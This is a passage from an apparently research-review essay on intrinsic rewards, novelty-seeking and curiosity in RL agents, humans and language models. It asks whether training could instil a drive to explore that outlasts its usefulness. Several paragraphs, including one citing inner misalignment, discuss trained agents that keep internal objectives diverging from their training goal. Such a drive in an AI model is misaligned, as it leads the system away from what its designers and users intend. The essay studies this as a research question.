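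Singh and colleagues describe the box-opening as exploration and play. But the reward function could depend only on the boxes and the agent's hunger, so it gave as much reward for the thousandth opening as for the first. The search had selected a fixed reward for half-open boxes, and the agent would still have received more reward by opening them even if the food had never come.

That persistence was useful here. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, contrasts such rewards with potential-based shaping, whose influence fades as the agent learns. A shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if its effect had lasted until the food arrived.

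### A lasting reward for whatever is not recent

The longer paper also describes a search that selected something much closer to a taste for novelty. A simulated bird lived in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could not see a worm until it reached the same square. Its reward was

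r = β₁ · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term, before weighting, is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.9 after 10 steps and 0.99 after 100.

The search set only the two weights, to 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions not taken recently. Repeating an action after 100 steps therefore earned 0.98, more than six times the reward for having eaten. Birds with this reward averaged 409 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 61 for birds that moved at random. Birds rewarded only for eating averaged about one, because their model of the world kept predicting worms where they had found them before.

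This reward depends on the bird's history, and the bird never stops receiving it for exploring. The search could not have produced a rule for stopping the reward, because the weights were constant. Such a rule would not have helped anyway, since there was always another hidden worm.

The preference was useful only because the birds were limited. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared birds given this reward with a bird that kept track of which corridors it had searched since its last meal and planned accordingly. That bird ate 0.115 worms per step with no reward for exploring, while the best exploring reward produced 0.075. In another version, the birds could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The exploring reward helped when that number was small, but once a bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the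 worm from anywhere, no added reward could improve on the reward for eating.

Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth. They did not give a far-sighted bird the reward selected for a short-sighted one. That test would show what happens when an agent no longer needs curiosity. The reward would still favor unfamiliar actions, so a bird that planned well might pursue them and eat fewer worms.

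### A reward function with a memory

Researchers can try every candidate when a reward function has only a few adjustable numbers. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) compares 312,130 reward functions this way. A neural network has too many weights for that, so *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients instead. Its reward function is a recurrent network whose input is the agent's whole lifetime so far, including its actions, the states it reached, the task rewards it earned and the points at which episodes ended. The agent's policy trains only on the rewards this network produces.

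The outer training adjusts the reward network's weights η along the gradient

∇J(η) = E[G · ∇log π(a | s) · ∂θ/∂η]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights and G for the task reward still to come in the lifetime. The last factor measures how a small change to the reward function would have changed the policy's weights, and the other two estimate how that change in weights would have affected task reward.

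Suppose an agent enters an unvisited room with probability 0.5, computed from a single weight as in the earlier example with doors. If the step size is 0.1, an extra reward of 1 for entering raises the weight by 0.05 and the probability of entering next time by 0.0125. If entering adds 0.2 to later task reward on average, the extra reward raises expected task reward by 0.0025, so training increases the extra reward. If the agent has already found what it needs and entering lowers later task reward by 0.2, the extra reward lowers expected task reward by 0.0025, so training reduces the extra reward. One network can learn both adjustments because its input shows which case applies.

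A complete calculation would pass through thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues stopped it after five and trained another network to estimate the task reward the agent would earn over the rest of its lifetime.

### Finding the goal and stopping

Their Empty Rooms world has four rooms and one invisible goal. The goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes, then moves for the next lifetime. Each episode starts in the same square and ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

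The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to return to the goal without exploring further. New agents learned more efficiently with this reward than with the task reward, either alone or with a count-based bonus. The count-based bonus also encouraged exploration at first, but it hindered the agent once it had found the goal, as did a curiosity bonus based on prediction error.

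The comparison favours the learned reward because it had already been trained on worlds of this kind, through 200,000 updates each averaged over 64 lifetimes. The bonuses carried over nothing from earlier lifetimes. A designer who knew there was only one goal could also have switched off the count-based bonus once the agent found the goal. The evidence that exploration stopped comes from maps of agents' first 3,000 steps. A count of detours after agents found the goal would have been stronger evidence.

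Another world, Random ABC, shows more clearly that the learned reward doesn't simply favour the unfamiliar. It contains three objects whose task rewards vary between lifetimes but stay fixed for all 50 episodes of a lifetime. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always goes to C earns 12.5 per lifetime on average. One that tries A and C once each, then keeps going to the better one, earns about 19.3. B is never better than C, so the agent has no reason to try B.

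The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C in the first few episodes and then return to the better one. It discouraged them from visiting B throughout, even though B was just as new and its exact value was also unknown. A lasting drive for novelty would have favoured trying all three objects.

### Why one search wrote a stopping rule

Zheng and colleagues argue that the 2009 experiments found only simple preferences because exhaustive search was too inefficient to find anything more complex. One interpretation is that a search limited to crude reward functions may install an unconditional liking, while a search whose reward functions can use the agent's history can install curiosity with a stopping rule. The experiments fit this interpretation but were not designed to test it, and their worlds and agents differed as well as their reward functions.

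The foraging birds show that access to history is not enough for a reward function to learn when exploration should stop. Their reward function used one fact about the past, how recently the bird had taken an action, and the search could adjust only the weight given to that fact. Learning a stopping rule requires a reward function that can represent whether further exploration is useful, and training worlds in which exploration eventually stops being useful.

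Zheng and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison with an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. When they replaced the recurrent reward network with one that received only the current step, task reward fell substantially, but they did not describe what behavior the simpler network encouraged. In Empty Rooms, that network could not have based rewards on which squares the agent had visited in earlier episodes.

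They also tried training the reward network on task reward from the current episode instead of the whole lifetime. This did worse in Random ABC and two other worlds. A visit to A ends the episode and may give a reward as low as -1, so an objective that ignores later episodes penalises the visit even when the information would be valuable in those episodes. The lifetime objective didn't show the same benefit in Empty Rooms, probably because exploring there can lead to the goal within the same episode.

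Current methods can search a wider range of reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces the field from the optimal reward problem to systems such as Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions as code and revises them based on how the trained policies perform. Such code could easily include a list of visited places and a condition for ending the novelty bonus. Whether a search would select that condition still depends on whether the test tasks penalise exploring for too long.

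### The curiosity is in the reward function

In these experiments, the policy and the reward function are separate networks, and only the reward network has a memory. As with a lifelong novelty bonus, the agent explores because its policy's weights keep changing in response to the reward.

If experimenters froze the policy before the agent found the goal, the agent would keep only an exploratory habit, even though the reward function can respond to novelty. Zheng and colleagues did not run this test. Even so, it would be unfair to call the agent incurious based on the policy alone, because the preference for unvisited places belongs to the larger system that includes the reward network, which is the part that the outer search passes on to new agents.

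Their transfer experiments show why the separation is useful. In Random ABC, they gave the learned reward to new agents whose movement controls were reversed, and to others that could also move diagonally. The reward still helped these agents learn. It also worked for agents using Q-learning, although it had been developed with a different learning algorithm. The reward depends on where the agent goes and not on which action takes it there, so it still applies when the controls change. Policies from two meta-learning methods did poorly with reversed controls. In the original setting, one of these methods, RL², outperformed the learned reward because its agents did not have to learn to move around from scratch.

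These tests changed how agents moved and learned, but not the objects or their range of values. They show that the reward can guide a different learner towards the same goals, but they don't show that its stopping rule works in a different kind of environment.

The worthless-information test would also need adjusting. In a lifetime of one episode, the policy would barely have time to respond to the reward, so its behaviour would reveal little. Experimenters could instead give the reward network a history in which the agent had visited C for 49 episodes and never tried A, then compare the network's rewards for going to each object in the last episode. A is worth 0 on average and C is worth at least that much, so a higher reward for A would suggest that the network was rewarding information the agent could no longer use. Such a history would be unusual in training, though, and the network might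 handle it badly.

### What if there were two goals?

Zheng and colleagues say the reward stops encouraging exploration because it "learned that there is only one goal". Every Empty Rooms world in training had only one goal, so "stop when you have found a goal" and "stop when further searching isn't worthwhile" led to the same behaviour, much as collecting keys and opening chests did when chests were plentiful.

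A world with two goals would separate these rules. Suppose the agent has found a goal worth 1 per episode, and there is some chance q that another goal is worth 2. If finding out takes m episodes that earn nothing, and T episodes remain, searching changes the expected total by

q(T − m) − m

With 190 episodes left and a search that takes 10, searching is worthwhile if q is above about 0.056. With 15 episodes left, the same search is never worthwhile. Training a reward network only on worlds with one goal would not teach it this calculation. The network would probably stop rewarding search too early. The agent would then show too little curiosity, returning competently to the first goal but missing the better one.

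In Random ABC, the method learned to encourage further searching, so the agent tried C even when A had already given a positive reward. In a version where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began discouraging the agent's usual choice a few episodes before the swap, which made the agent's behaviour more varied and helped it adapt. But Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward function for each world, and did not test whether a function trained in one would change its stopping rule in another.

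Testing on new tasks of the same kind would not settle this. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), which trains a model to propose reward functions, reports that performance rose on test tasks as well as on the validation tasks used to score the proposals. That is evidence against overfitting to particular tasks. But if every world in both sets has one goal, a rule that always stops at the first goal will do well on both.

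Testing the agent in a world with no goal would also be informative. Once the agent had visited every square, the network could stop encouraging exploration because nothing was new, or continue because no task reward had appeared. In the second case, the agent would keep exploring after it had become useless to do so, even though the same network promptly stopped encouraging exploration in training.

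### Curiosity that ends with an answer

Psychologists use the term specific curiosity for the desire for a particular piece of information. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) argue that this desire ends when the person gets the answer. Someone reading a mystery wants to know who committed the crime, but doesn't keep rereading the page that reveals it. By contrast, an animal that gets food by pressing a lever will keep pressing it.

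The Empty Rooms reward resembles specific curiosity about where the goal is. The foraging birds' reward is closer to a general appetite for variety, since finding a worm does not reduce the bird's reward for actions it hasn't taken recently. Both only loosely resemble human curiosity. Ady and colleagues describe specific curiosity as requiring a person to recognise something they don't know and direct their actions towards finding it out. The experiments don't show that the reward network represents the goal's location as a question.

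Ady and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence that human curiosity ends in this way is limited. In one experiment they cite, people who saw a blurred picture and then the clear version reported less curiosity than people who saw only the blurred one. In another, people who had been curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had received the first answer. Ady and colleagues take this to mean that curiosity about one question ends but leaves a person ready to become curious about another.

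They also describe what they call voluntary exposure, a preference for situations that make one curious. A reader who finishes a mystery loses interest in that plot but may go straight back to the bookshop for another. So curiosity about each question can end while an appetite for new questions persists, and that appetite could itself be a lasting drive. An agent that stops exploring once it has found the goal might have such an appetite too, but it could not show up in Empty Rooms. Experimenters could test for it by letting the agent give up some task reward to enter a new set of rooms, where it could look for another hidden goal that carried no reward.

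## Human curiosity and the argument from evolution

People often keep seeking new things after a particular search has ended. Modirshanechi and colleagues measured this by placing a version of the noisy TV on the way to a cash prize, and some participants kept exploring it even after they had found the best prize. The argument from evolution starts from behaviour like this. Natural selection seems to have left people with a drive that operates even when it brings them nothing, so training might leave an artificial agent with one too.

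### Searching on after the best prize

Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by clicking one of three discs below each picture. Three pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Six formed a path to the goals, two were traps whose only exit led back to the start, and the other 50 formed a random region. From the fourth picture on the path, one disc took the participant to a random picture in this region. Each picture there had two discs that led to another random picture in the region and one that always led back to the path.

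Each participant had to reach a goal five times and earned its value each time. They knew the three goals had different values, but they didn't know that the researchers had set the odds so that a participant would almost certainly reach the same goal every time. Among the 57 people in the analysis, 21 had a goal worth 2 francs, 19 had one worth 3 and 17 had one worth 4. After the first success, the 2-franc group had good reason to look for a more valuable goal, while the 4-franc group had none.

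People with a less valuable goal searched longer in the later rounds and spent more of their time in the random region. The 2 franc group searched about as long in the fifth round as in the second, which the value of information does not easily explain. With four rounds left, finding the 4 franc goal could have added 8 francs to a participant's earnings, but in the last round it could add only 2. Each failed search also gave participants reason to expect less from the next one. However, the evidence for a constant search time is modest, because the data were only 3.7 times more probable if there was no trend than if there was one.

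Some people in the 4 franc group also kept exploring the random region. They were probably not lost, since all three groups could afterwards draw much of the network from memory, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole path correctly. This comes close to the worthless-information test, but the participants gave up only time, because their pay depended on the goals they reached and not on how long they took. Some may also have hoped to find a shorter route.

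The researchers left six people out of the analysis. Two had not finished, and four had taken more than three times their group's average number of actions in the later rounds, which the researchers treated as a sign of inattention. Three of those four were in the 4 franc group. They may have been inattentive, but they could also have been the keenest explorers.

### Why novelty fitted better than information

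Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared the participants' choices with those of four simulated learners. Besides money, one learner sought novelty, one surprise and one information gain. The fourth sought only money but started with optimistic estimates of what its actions would earn. They fitted each learner to two-thirds of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the rest. The novelty-seeking learner gave the best predictions for most people in every group, and the one seeking information gain came second. By the fifth round, the novelty-seeking learner predicted more than 60 per cent of individual choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

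The logarithmic measure of novelty from the first section helps explain why the random region stayed attractive. Someone who spent all their time there would see each of its 50 pictures on about 2 per cent of moves, so each picture would have a novelty score of 3.9. If they instead divided their time evenly among the path's six pictures, each would have a score of 1.8. The region therefore never becomes as familiar as the path. Information gain, by contrast, falls towards zero once a person understands that the region is random.

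The researchers are cautious about what this comparison can establish. They describe their model, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, as a way of summarising thousands of choices rather than a theory of how people think. The learners that sought surprise and information gain also reproduced several of the broad patterns, though less accurately.

### Choosing new options that are no better

Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, gave people a simpler choice. Fifteen students played farmers on a series of planets and repeatedly chose between two crops. One was available on every planet, and they knew it paid off half the time. The other was replaced by a new crop every 9 to 19 trials. These changing crops all paid off 75 per cent of the time on fertile planets and 25 per cent on infertile ones. After a few bad crops, a student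 had reason to expect the next to be bad too. Flimm and colleagues report that participants nevertheless chose the novel option from the poor context in more than 40 per cent of trials.

Some of this could be a reasonable gamble. Suppose a student believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a new crop succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and that otherwise it succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Trying it once lowers the expected reward by 0.2. If the crop stays for 14 trials and a single trial revealed its quality, the information would be worth 0.1 × 0.25 × 13, or about 0.33, which is more than the expected loss. But a single harvest is weak evidence. If the student needs two trials, the expected loss rises to 0.4, which is more than the information would then be worth (0.3).

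New options are usually also uncertain, so it is hard to tell whether novelty or uncertainty attracts people to them. Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Novelty and Uncertainty Interact to Regulate the Balance Between Exploration and Exploitation*. In their experiment, 32 people chose between slot machines in 20 imaginary casinos. Each casino reset the odds on every machine, so a machine that participants recognised from an earlier casino was at first as uncertain as a new one. Each visit lasted 18 to 23 choices, and participants knew to expect about 20.

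As a visit went on, people became less willing to choose uncertain machines. Instrumental exploration predicts this, because they had less time left to use what they learned. But new machines became more attractive over the same period. A second sample of 79 people showed the same preference for novelty and aversion to uncertainty.

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing whether people seek information they cannot use. As the first section noted, an agent might explore on the last pull because it does not realise the game is ending. These participants grew more reluctant to choose uncertain machines, which suggests that they did realise it. Their preference for new machines is therefore hard to explain as a search for useful information.

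People's preference for novelty could still be a mistake about reward. Cockburn and colleagues conclude that people expect too much from new machines and choose them in an attempt to win, not because they value novelty itself. In the experiment with the 61 pictures, however, the learner that relied on optimism alone fitted the choices less well than the one that sought novelty. The tasks differ too much for either result to settle the matter. Asking participants, just before they choose, how much they expect a new machine to pay would help distinguish the two explanations. Gershman and Niv collected such predictions in a separate experiment, where participants used a slider to rate how likely each crop was to pay off.

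### The noisy TV in people

Modirshanechi and colleagues note that their result appears to contradict a long-standing belief that people are not prone to the noisy-TV problem. Unlike a screen of static, though, their random region let participants decide when to move on, as if they were changing channels, and each channel showed a distinct picture. The researchers compare this to endless scrolling on social media, where people keep looking for new videos even though they have more rewarding things to do.

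Other experiments suggest that people lose interest when they stop learning. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, asked 55 people to guess where a cartoon character would reappear from behind a hedge. Some of the three characters were harder to predict than others. Participants earned nothing for guessing correctly and could switch characters at any time. They tended to switch when their guesses had stopped improving, whereas the character's familiarity had no reliable effect on when they switched. Poli and colleagues conclude that both learning progress and novelty guided exploration overall, and that people avoided extreme uncertainty.

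According to the introduction to *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, adults report the most curiosity about trivia questions when they are moderately unsure of the answer, and infants pay most attention to sequences that are neither very simple nor very complex. There is some evidence of the same pattern in macaques.

These findings are compatible with an attraction to the random region. Poli and colleagues offered only three characters, which soon became familiar, while the random region had 50 pictures. People may find unpredictability dull or unpleasant and still be drawn to many distinct new things that teach them nothing. The casino experiment found both tendencies in the same people.

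### The argument by steps

The argument from evolution to trained agents has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured curiosity because information helped animals survive and reproduce.
2. Selection produced a drive towards new things, rather than a calculation of what information is worth.
3. That drive now operates in situations where information does not pay.
4. Training by gradient descent resembles natural selection.
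5. Trained agents may therefore acquire a drive to explore that outlasts its usefulness.

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), describe a popular hypothesis that the intrinsic rewards behind curiosity evolved to support survival. They simulated agents in many artificial worlds and gave each agent one of six intrinsic rewards. Seeking information gain was usually the best way to discover every state and learn how the world worked. Seeking novelty was usually best for continuing to visit all states evenly, which is useful if food might appear in a previously empty place. Agents that sought a mixture of the two did close to the best possible on all these measures and were also very good at collecting ordinary reward.

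Seeking novelty can greatly shorten a search. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people to find a goal in a network of pictures without giving them any sign of progress. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000 actions on average, but the participants needed 118. Wrong choices often led to traps, so the traps soon became familiar and the pictures near the goal remained the most novel. Heading for unfamiliar pictures therefore brought people closer to the goal before they knew where it was.

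Such results show that curiosity could have been useful to our ancestors, but they cannot show that it evolved for this reason. Gruaz and colleagues also found that the ranking of the six rewards depended heavily on the structure of the world. Novelty can also be dangerous, and selection seems to have produced caution as well as curiosity. Gershman and Niv review evidence that many animals hesitate to eat unfamiliar food, and that some go two or three days without eating when familiar food comes in an unfamiliar container.

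### A drive, a shortcut or a learned expectation

Selection might have favoured a simple attraction to novelty because the value of information is hard to calculate, even in a small task. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* points out that someone choosing between three options would have to track the average reward and its variability for each, six quantities in all. Adding some value to whatever is new is much easier, and in nature new things are usually uncertain.

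Some responses to novelty also look innate. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, reports that animals of many species turn towards new or surprising things almost immediately and investigate them for longer than familiar ones. Because this reaction is so widespread, the review suggests that animals evolved to have it. But a reflex to look at something new is much simpler than a willingness to give up reward for novelty.

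Gershman and Niv offer a different explanation, in which people and animals learn what to expect from new things. In their slider experiment, students predicted higher rewards for a crop they had never seen if other crops on the same planet had done well. The students couldn't influence the rewards on those trials, so they had no reason to rate a crop highly in order to learn about it. The same theory can explain why animals that have received electric shocks are less willing to approach new objects, and why laboratory rats are more attracted to novelty than wild ones. (Breeders have also kept laboratory rats apart from wild rats for many generations, so inherited differences may contribute.)

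People may learn to like novelty because new things have usually turned out well for them. If so, evolution need not have given them a drive to seek it, and the human evidence is more relevant to what an agent learns during training than to what an outer selection process builds into it.

The best evidence against a purely learned preference comes from Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*. They gave a version of the casino task to 122 people aged 8 to 27. When two options had nearly the same expected reward, children and adolescents chose the newer one 59 per cent of the time, and adults 58 per cent. The preference for novelty hardly changed with age, but children chose the more uncertain option 53 per cent of the time and adults only 42 per cent. If people learned both attitudes from experience, we might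 expect both to change. However, children could have learned to prefer novelty before the age of eight.

### Paying for what is of no use

The claim that people and animals are curious even when it brings them no benefit has the most support. Gershman and Niv cite experiments in which rats gave up food to press a lever that switched on a visual stimulus, and crossed an electrified grid to reach something new. In Bennett and colleagues' lottery experiment, participants chose to see the useless early information on 44 per cent of trials and lost 2.9 per cent of their available winnings by doing so. Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *When knowledge hurts*, found that people would accept a painful stimulus to learn the result of a coin flip immediately, although knowing it could not change what they won. The last two experiments concern information rather than novelty, so they support the general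 claim about curiosity more than the specific claim about novelty-seeking.

The harms in these experiments are all small or brief. A person who loses 3 per cent of the winnings in a laboratory game may still benefit from curiosity over a lifetime. The experiments support the claim that people are sometimes curious when it is useless to them, which is enough for the argument, but not the claim that curiosity has stopped being useful to people in general.

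### The human novelty bonus has not stopped

Human curiosity is hard to compare with novelty-seeking in trained agents because the human brain appears to go on producing a novelty bonus, whereas the removal test stops an agent's.

*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008) describes a brain-imaging experiment with 15 adults. On each trial, they chose one of four landscape pictures, each with its own fixed chance of winning them a pound. They had already seen half of the pictures in a separate task with no winnings, so the new pictures were no more uncertain than the familiar ones. The new pictures were also no better on average. In the model that best fitted their choices, a new picture started with a value of 41 pence and a familiar one with 37, so novelty was worth about 4 pence.

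The researchers looked for this difference in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain whose activity follows the gap between the reward a person expects and the one they get. Activity there also followed the part of the gap that came from the extra 4 pence. Participants whose choices showed a larger novelty bonus had a stronger signal in this region and in the midbrain. These are correlations, so the signal may have reflected the choices rather than caused them.

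Animal studies suggest a source for such a signal. According to *Curiosity-driven exploration*, new stimuli activate some of the dopamine neurons that also respond to unexpected reward. In *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, Wang, Lak and colleagues propose a model in which these neurons produce a brief novelty signal that helps an animal explore. The response to an object fades as the object becomes familiar, but another new object can trigger the response again. In this respect, the signal resembles an episodic bonus more than a lifelong one.

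No one has followed this signal throughout a person's life. The imaging study tested young adults, and Nussenbaum and colleagues measured choices only up to age 27. Still, the evidence suggests that the human novelty bonus continues at least into adulthood. Human curiosity then shows a drive that has outlasted its function but is still rewarded. Someone who scrolls through videos late into the night is like an agent whose designers left the bonus on after the task no longer needed it. We would expect such an agent to keep exploring, since it is still rewarded for novelty.

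A removal test in people would have to suppress the brain's response to novelty and then measure whether they still sought new things. Dopamine drugs can alter this response in the striatum, but they also affect how people learn from ordinary rewards. If people on such a drug explored less, it would be hard to tell whether they had lost interest in novelty or in ordinary rewards.

A defender of the argument could object that this comparison misplaces the reward. Evolution's counterpart to the training reward is reproductive success. The brain's novelty signal is part of the agent that selection produced, just as an internal objective would be part of a trained network. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution this way to illustrate inner misalignment, since selection favoured reproductive success but people pursue many other things. On this view, people do have a drive that persists after the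 outer criterion stops favouring it.

The objection is fair, but it makes the human case an example of the easier version of the removal test. Endless video feeds have existed for less than one human generation, so natural selection has had almost no time to change how people respond to them. In this respect, people are like agents with frozen weights. Their behavior therefore doesn't show whether the drive for novelty would survive a long period of selection against it.

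### Genes and gradients

The two processes also change behaviour in very different ways. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome described only the brain, it would hold less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection. Genes therefore can't specify most of what an adult does. They can set up a brain that learns and some signals that guide its learning, and a general response to unfamiliar things is simple enough to be one of those signals.

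Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent loses reward by opening a door to an unexplored room on the last step of an episode. The next update can make that action less likely when time is short, with little effect on exploration early in an episode. Natural selection can't make such a precise correction. Wasting an afternoon exploring barely affects how many children a person has, and selection can act on that effect only through genes that also influence many other things.

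Natural selection and gradient descent differ in a way that weakens the argument from human curiosity to trained agents. Selection may have produced a general drive to explore because it had no practical way to specify when exploring is worthwhile. Gradient descent can teach an agent many separate exceptions to such a drive, and the result could be a good approximation to the value of information or a collection of habits.

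However, precise corrections help only if training includes situations that call for them, as the agents that collected surplus keys showed. The genome's limited capacity is a reason to expect evolution to produce such drives, but it doesn't rule them out in trained agents.

### Could the weights play the part of the genome?

Meta-reinforcement learning provides a reply to the objection about genes. Training changes the agent's weights across tasks, as evolution changes a genome across generations. Within a task the weights stay fixed, and the agent learns only through its memory, as a person learns within a lifetime. Training might build a preference for novelty into the weights, and nothing the agent learned during a single task could then remove it. The agent might learn that new things were useless in its current task and still prefer them, like the people who chose new slot machines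 when a visit was nearly over.

This restores an important part of the analogy and at least partly answers the point about the continuing bonus. An agent trained this way could develop an internal signal that makes new things attractive, even if its designers never gave it a novelty bonus, and that signal would remain after the weights were frozen. Both the person and the agent would then have an internal reward for novelty that came from an outer process which never rewarded novelty as such.

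The narrow channel is still missing, though. A recurrent network with 1,024 LSTM units, the size Parisi and colleagues used for their explorers, has more than 4 million weights in its recurrent connections alone, while its memory holds 2,048 numbers. The weights, which pass from one task to the next, are about 2,000 times more numerous than the values in memory, which change as the agent learns within a task. In people the proportions are reversed, since the genome is tiny compared with the brain that does the learning. A network with millions of weights can store detailed rules about when to explore, so it does not have to rely on a general liking for novelty.

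Lange and Sprekeler's agents learned to take the remaining time into account. People also do this when they avoid uncertain machines, but their preference for new machines grows at the same time. No one has found that combination in a meta-trained agent, but experiments so far have not offered agents a choice between a new option and an equally uncertain familiar one.

A search over reward functions is closer to evolution in this respect, because it passes on only the reward function. When the reward function had two adjustable numbers, the search gave the foraging birds a lasting preference for variety. When it was a whole network, it learned when to stop encouraging exploration. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that the results depended on how much information the reward function could carry.

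Researchers could vary that size directly by training agents with memory on the same set of tasks, but letting the outer loop change only a hundred numbers in some agents, such as the strengths of a few built-in signals for novelty and reward, and millions of weights in others. Each agent would then play games in which it first had to show that it could recognise the end. Its final choice would be between a new option and a familiar one with equally uncertain odds. If a narrow channel turns useful exploration into a general drive, the agents with only a hundred adjustable numbers should give up more reward for the new option.

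## Language models trained to explore or to be curious

A language model first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Some developers then train it further to explore or sound curious. They may reward it for solving games that require it to gather information, give it extra reward for unfamiliar reasoning, or teach it a curious character. None of the experiments on these methods described here included the worthless-information test, which checks whether a model will give up reward for novelty it cannot use.

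### Several attempts at the same puzzle

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies meta-reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. The model gets up to three attempts at a puzzle. After a failed attempt, it writes a note on what went wrong, then tries again with the note and a record of the attempt in its prompt. Its weights stay the same between attempts. Training uses only task reward, and the reward in each later attempt counts 0.6 times as much as in the one before.

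The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats every attempt as separate. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version of the model solved.

| Task | Training | 1 attempt | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | Meta | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
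| | Meta | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, a simulated online shop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | Meta | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper, the meta-trained model did worse on its first attempt but much better by the third. If a solved board counts as 1, its results are worth

0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 = 0.60

compared with 0.54 for the other model, so the weaker first attempt was worthwhile. The model may have given up some early success to gather information. But it also had less practice at first attempts. Ordinary training used 24 first attempts per puzzle for each update, and meta-training only 8.

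A simple check would be to tell the model that it has only one attempt. If it then solved more boards, it had probably been exploring for the sake of later attempts. Jiang and colleagues did not report this comparison. They also ended each trial at the first success, so the model could not keep exploring after solving the puzzle.

They tested the model on new tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household. After training on four kinds of chore, the meta-trained model succeeded at cooling and placing an object 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent after ordinary training. For placing two objects, the figures were 50.2 and 36.0 per cent. The new tasks were not very different from the old ones, since one of the training chores was heating and placing an object.

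### Curiosity that stops at the answer

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of tasks. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten groups of games, including twenty questions, Battleship and murder mysteries. The model played each game many times. They then paired the run that succeeded in the fewest turns with one that had failed or taken much longer, and trained the model to prefer the first.

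Tajwar and colleagues wanted their model to gather only the information that a task requires, which they distinguish from intrinsic motivation. If one run of twenty questions finds the answer in 8 questions and another takes 15 because the model asked about things it did not need to know, training favours the shorter run. It therefore directly discourages useless curiosity. After training, the model's average success rate was 47 per cent higher in relative terms, and it needed fewer turns.

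The researchers tested the model on unfamiliar games by leaving one group of games out of training at a time. Without any training on slot machines, the model's success rate at identifying the best arm of one rose from 42.25 to 62.25 per cent, though it hardly improved at the code-breaking game Mastermind. Only the final guess counted towards the slot machine score, so pulling an unfamiliar arm did not lose any reward. The result shows that the model learned to explore better, but not that it would stop exploring when doing so reduced its reward.

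*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also uses different games for training (such as Minesweeper and Blackjack) and testing (such as Mastermind and an unknown maze). Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *MAGE* that their meta-trained agents adapt to opponents they have not met before. Such tests show whether skill transfers to a new setting. To test whether a preference for novelty transfers, researchers would have to record what the model looks for in the new setting, including after it has what it needs for the task.

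### Rewarding coverage of a world

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for exploring text-based worlds. For each world, they listed checkpoints, such as places, objects and possible actions. The model explored without a task and earned a reward equal to the share of checkpoints it found. For every exploration run, training also included five task runs, which were rewarded only for success.

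With Qwen3-4B, this raised average task success to 77.2 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent after training on tasks alone. When the models failed a task, they spent 7.5 per cent of their actions seeking information, compared with 1.0 per cent after task-only training, and repeated themselves much less.

Those task runs did not reward coverage, so the model's exploring had carried over to a situation without the bonus. This is close to the easier version of the removal test, but the model was failing and may well have needed the information. Its behaviour in successful runs would be better evidence, especially whether it kept exploring after finding everything the task required.

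A harder version of the removal test would train a model on coverage reward first and then on task reward alone. Ye and colleagues instead alternated the two throughout training. They also measured how task-only training affected models that had never received the coverage reward. When asked to explore freely, Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent of the checkpoints before task training and 18.8 per cent after it. Qwen2.5-7B found 22.2 per cent before and 12.6 per cent after. Task reward can therefore reduce exploration, although the models may simply have become worse at following an instruction to explore.

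The researchers also altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing the conditions for some actions and adding distractor objects. Models trained to explore lost less of their task success than models trained only on tasks. Measuring how long each model spent on the distractors would have come closer to testing whether the models sought novelty.

### A bonus for unfamiliar reasoning

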